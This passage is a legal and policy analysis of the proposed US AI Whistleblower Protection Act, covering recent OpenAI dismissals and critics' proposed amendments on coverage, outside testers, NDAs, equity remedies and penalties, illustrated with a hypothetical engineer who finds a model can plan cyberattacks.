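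Two other OpenAI employees are closer to the kind of whistleblower the bill would protect. Months before the break-in, they warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a letter that 20 House Democrats sent Altman on October 29. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The bill would protect this kind of internal warning to people with the power to act if the employees reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific. Constantin's account of the letter does not mention either employee being punished.

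Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the letter, had already written that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers." He and his colleagues asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. Such a promise would protect only OpenAI's workers, as the company's 2024 concessions did, but it could cover disclosures to groups like METR, which Grassley's bill leaves out.

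No public statement by Grassley about the dismissals can be found. The researchers do not mention him or the bill in their letter. They ask OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations.

Koch and his co-writers used the case to argue against letting AI companies police themselves. They pointed out that OpenAI fired the researchers two days after joining a White House accord that committed companies to work with outside evaluators. It is unclear whether they or other advocates have explicitly cited the firings as a reason to pass Grassley's bill.

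Advocates had already made a similar argument about an earlier firing. In August, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of the executive objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. Timing alone does not prove retaliation, but the bill could protect objections made inside the company, and the executive would need to show only that they contributed to the dismissal. The three researchers would have difficulty showing that they had made a protected disclosure at all.

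## Criticism of what the bill covers

The most detailed criticism of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act comes from people who want Congress to pass it. Gitau and colleagues propose 12 amendments in a joint analysis published in July 2026 by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and a think tank, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. In a follow-up article in August, three of the four authors (Sayidali and colleagues) focus on nondisclosure agreements, unpaid testers and lost equity.

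A variation on Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example helps test the objections. An engineer at an AI company finds in an internal test that a new model can plan damaging cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff can get around in an afternoon, publicly overstates how well they performed, and releases the model. Whether the bill protects the engineer depends on when she speaks, whom she tells and who pays her. No court has interpreted the bill, so the answers here are only readings of its text.

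### Did the company "appropriately respond"?

Apart from security lapses, the bill covers lawful conduct only if it is a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues call this condition unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They object that a worker would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that the bill does not define an appropriate response. They also warn that an employer could use any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defense.

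If the engineer told a member of Congress that the safeguards were useless and was fired for it, the company would cite the safeguards as its response. She would probably still be protected, because the U.S. Senate text covers conduct that she "reasonably believes" is a violation. She would have to justify her belief that the response was inadequate, without having to prove it. Safeguards that fail in an afternoon would be good evidence for her. The "double burden" is therefore lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest.

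The condition could do more harm if she reports the danger sooner. Suppose she takes the result to her manager on the day of the test, and he fires her that evening to keep the release on schedule. When she reported it, the company had not yet failed to deal with the danger. Her lawyer could argue that firing her was itself the failure, but that came after her report. So the bill might give less protection to someone who reports a danger immediately than to someone who waits for the company to mishandle it.

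Gitau and colleagues would delete the condition, so that reporting the danger would be enough. The best argument for keeping it is that most advanced models have some dangerous abilities, which a company may already have under control. Without the condition, an employee could claim protection for reporting a problem that her employer had solved. But the company would lose only the ability to punish her for the report, so the case for deletion seems strong.

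The words "substantial and specific" would still exclude trivial complaints, but they set a much lower bar than California's SB 53, whose thresholds are more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If the engineer's test showed that the model could disable a regional hospital network, injuring a dozen people and costing $200 million, the danger would fall below SB 53's thresholds but very likely meet Grassley's standard. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe under the same standard in the law for federal employees.

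### Violations of state law

The other half of the bill's definition of an AI violation covers only violations of federal law. If the company repeated its overstated results in a safety report that California requires, an engineer who reported only that false filing might have no federal claim.

Gitau and colleagues would extend the definition to state laws on the development, deployment or use of AI. They point out that the law for federal employees protects reports of violations of "any law." They accept that their change would add legal complications.

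In this example, the gap is narrower than it looks because the engineer could report the danger as well as the false filing. It would matter more if a company broke a state disclosure rule without endangering anyone, though the state's own law might still protect an employee who reported it.

The paper also proposes adding state regulators and attorneys general to the list of officials a worker may tell. The bill already protects reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" and does not require that agency to be federal. An engineer who reported a danger to California's attorney general would have a good argument that the bill covered her, but naming state officials in the bill would remove the doubt.

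The bill protects employees for giving information, but not for refusing orders. If a manager told an employee to write a misleading public summary and she explained why she refused, her explanation might count as an internal report. If she just didn't write it, she would probably have no protection.

A colleague who helped her collect the test records would be in a similar position, because the bill protects people who help with an official investigation but not those who help someone prepare a report before an investigation begins. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect both people, as the law for federal employees already does.

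### Outside evaluators and unpaid testers

AI companies often give independent testing organizations early access to a model, sometimes without paying them. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work, so it would not treat a company as the employer of a tester it doesn't pay. Gitau and colleagues conclude that if such a tester discovered a danger and told Congress about misstated results, and the company cut off her access, she would have no claim against it.

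An employee of a testing organization who reports an AI company's violation would have some protection from her own employer. The bill does not require the violation to be her employer's, so if the testing organization fired her to stay on good terms with the AI company, she could bring a claim against the organization. But the claim could not restore her access to the model.

A volunteer tester would have even less protection. A lawyer could argue that the bill's broad phrase "any compensation" includes free use of a model, but a tester would be unwise to rely on that argument.

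Gitau and colleagues would have the bill cover anyone who is given access by a company, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They would also widen the definition of "employer" to include a company that can influence the person's work through a contract, whether or not it pays them.

The critics' best precedent is the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Grassley wrote with Senator Patrick Leahy to protect people who report shareholder fraud. The two senators later complained that the Labor Department was reading it too narrowly. The department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also protected employees of a public company's contractors.

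The precedent is not exact, because those workers had jobs to lose, whereas an outside tester may lose only access that the AI company had no duty to give. Companies might respond to the amendment by admitting fewer testers. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a law firm's alert about a separate proposal for the Defense Department, raises a similar concern that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if those models are subject to broad reporting, but it offers no evidence that this has happened. The risk is greatest where access is voluntary, so the amendment would work better alongside a law requiring companies to admit evaluators.

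Freelancers whom the AI company pays directly do not have this problem, because the original bill already covers current and former independent contractors, as the July analysis recognizes. Luskin reads it the same way in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Sayidali and colleagues seem to suggest otherwise when they credit Grassley and Coons's amendment to the defense bill with "extending protection to contractors."

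Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections "nearly identical" to the bill's. The Congressional Record entry does not include the amendment's text, so it is unclear whether the amendment widens the coverage of contractors in some other way, for example to people on a staffing agency's payroll.

### Going public

Gitau and colleagues would also protect a worker who goes public, which the bill does not, in any of three situations:

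- she has already reported the danger through internal or official channels, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time
- she reasonably believes the danger to public safety or health is imminent and serious
- she reasonably believes that reporting through those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence

Their proposal would not protect the disclosure of classified information. They argue that it could replace heavier regulation, because companies could move quickly if employees were free to alert the public when something went wrong.

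In the example, the first situation is the easiest to defend because the engineer has given the authorities a chance to act and the public is already using the model. The third is much looser. Most whistleblowers have some reason to fear retaliation, so many could skip the official channels, which would undermine the aim of keeping those channels as the normal route.

Unlike a confidential report, publication could also help attackers if the engineer included the exact prompts that made the model plan an attack. The proposed conditions do not limit how much detail she may release. A better version might protect her for warning that the safeguards fail, but not for publishing instructions for defeating them.

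### Agreements that deter people from speaking

The bill would stop a company from using an NDA to take away an engineer's right to report. But if her contract forbids her to discuss test results with "any third party," she may assume that this includes the government and stay quiet. She would then have no retaliation claim, because the company had not punished her.

Gitau and colleagues propose making it unlawful to impede or discourage a protected report, including through a contract that a worker could reasonably read as forbidding one. They base this on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone from impeding communications with the agency. The SEC can act on a contract's wording without showing that it silenced a particular employee. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements relied on this kind of protection.

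Companies might object that the ban would put ordinary NDAs in doubt, which Grassley has said he does not want. But they could probably comply by adding a clear sentence to their contracts saying that nothing in them prevents reports protected by the Act. That is a small burden, and employees would learn from the sentence about rights they might not know they had.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. The SEC can bring its own cases under Rule 21F-17, whereas Grassley's bill relies on a worker to file a complaint, and the people most deterred by an NDA are the least likely to file one. Gitau and colleagues separately propose letting the Labor Department fine companies for breaking the bill's main ban on retaliation. If Congress adopted the NDA proposal, it would make sense to extend those fines to companies whose contracts discourage reports.

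### Lost equity

If a company fires an engineer for making a protected report, the bill entitles her to double back pay but does not mention equity, which is a large part of many AI workers' pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with equity making up 44% to 57% of it.

They think the bill as written probably lets a worker recover vested equity, and perhaps count unvested equity (shares she has not yet earned) as back pay or other damages. But courts have often treated such losses as speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages.

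The amount at stake could be large. Suppose the engineer earned $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and the company's share price stayed flat during two years without work. Before interest, she might receive:

| How a court treats the equity | Approximate award |
|---|---|
| It doubles her lost cash pay and awards nothing for equity | $1.1 million |
| It doubles her lost cash pay and adds the equity once, as damages | $1.7 million |
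| It counts the equity as back pay and doubles both | $2.2 million |

Gitau and colleagues would add equity and "equity-like compensation" to the definition of back pay. The current text already provides for compensatory damages and any other appropriate remedy, so a court could compensate the engineer fully without an amendment. But she has to decide whether to speak before she knows what a court will do, and the amendment would help her most at that point.

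Doubling the equity is harder to justify. Shares in a fast-growing company can multiply in value during a lawsuit, so doubling them could give a whistleblower a windfall far greater than her loss. Congress could guarantee full recovery of equity and double only the cash.

### Visas, fines and timing

Many AI workers need an employer to sponsor their visas, so losing a job could force them to leave the country. The bill's ban on discriminating "in any other manner" might cover a company that withdrew its sponsorship in retaliation, but winning a case later would be little use to someone who had already left. Gitau and colleagues propose giving workers work authorization and protection from deportation for up to two years at a time while a complaint is pending. They also propose letting courts issue orders to protect workers' jobs during a case.

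They propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and up to $10,000 for individuals. A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined $50 million for retaliating against the engineer, far more than it would have to pay her.

They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison, or up to five years if the victim had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. The engineer disclosed such a danger, so the heavier penalty would apply to the kind of case the bill was written for. It would probably also make the bill harder to pass.

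Another proposal, borrowed from California, would have courts presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company shows otherwise. This would help an engineer fired a month after making a report. But under the bill, she already needs to show only that the report contributed to her firing, and the timing can help her do that. The presumption could also encourage employees who expect to be fired to file weak reports first.

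### Trade secrets and speculative claims

The opposite worry is that the bill, or an amended version of it, would protect too much. The bill's list of permitted recipients already excludes competitors. It also wouldn't protect an engineer for hacking into a colleague's account to collect evidence, because it covers only a "lawful act."

The U.S. Senate text does not limit how much confidential material a whistleblower may hand over. If she gave a member of Congress an AI model's full technical design along with test results, the company could object that the results alone would have been enough to explain the danger. The bill also does not require the recipient to keep the material secret. Congress could address both problems by protecting only disclosures reasonably necessary to explain the danger and requiring officials to guard the trade secrets they receive.

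The word "lawful" might also work against honest whistleblowers. A company could argue that the engineer broke trade secret law by passing on the test results, so her report was not lawful. The bill's ban on waivers would defeat an argument based on her contract, but not necessarily one based on a statute. An explicit exemption for confidential reports to the government would settle the question.

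The bill gives less protection to speculative reports. If the engineer reported that a model the company had not yet trained might someday escape human control, an employer could argue that the danger was not specific. A test showing that the released model can plan an attack is much stronger evidence. Deleting the condition about an appropriate response would not change this, since she would still need a reasonable belief in a specific danger.

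Broad protection becomes riskier when several amendments are combined. For example, an outside tester who feared retaliation could take a company's confidential results straight to the press, and if she turned out to be wrong, the company could not make them secret again. The proposals to cover early warnings, clarify NDAs and protect equity do not carry that risk, because they would not change who may receive disclosures.
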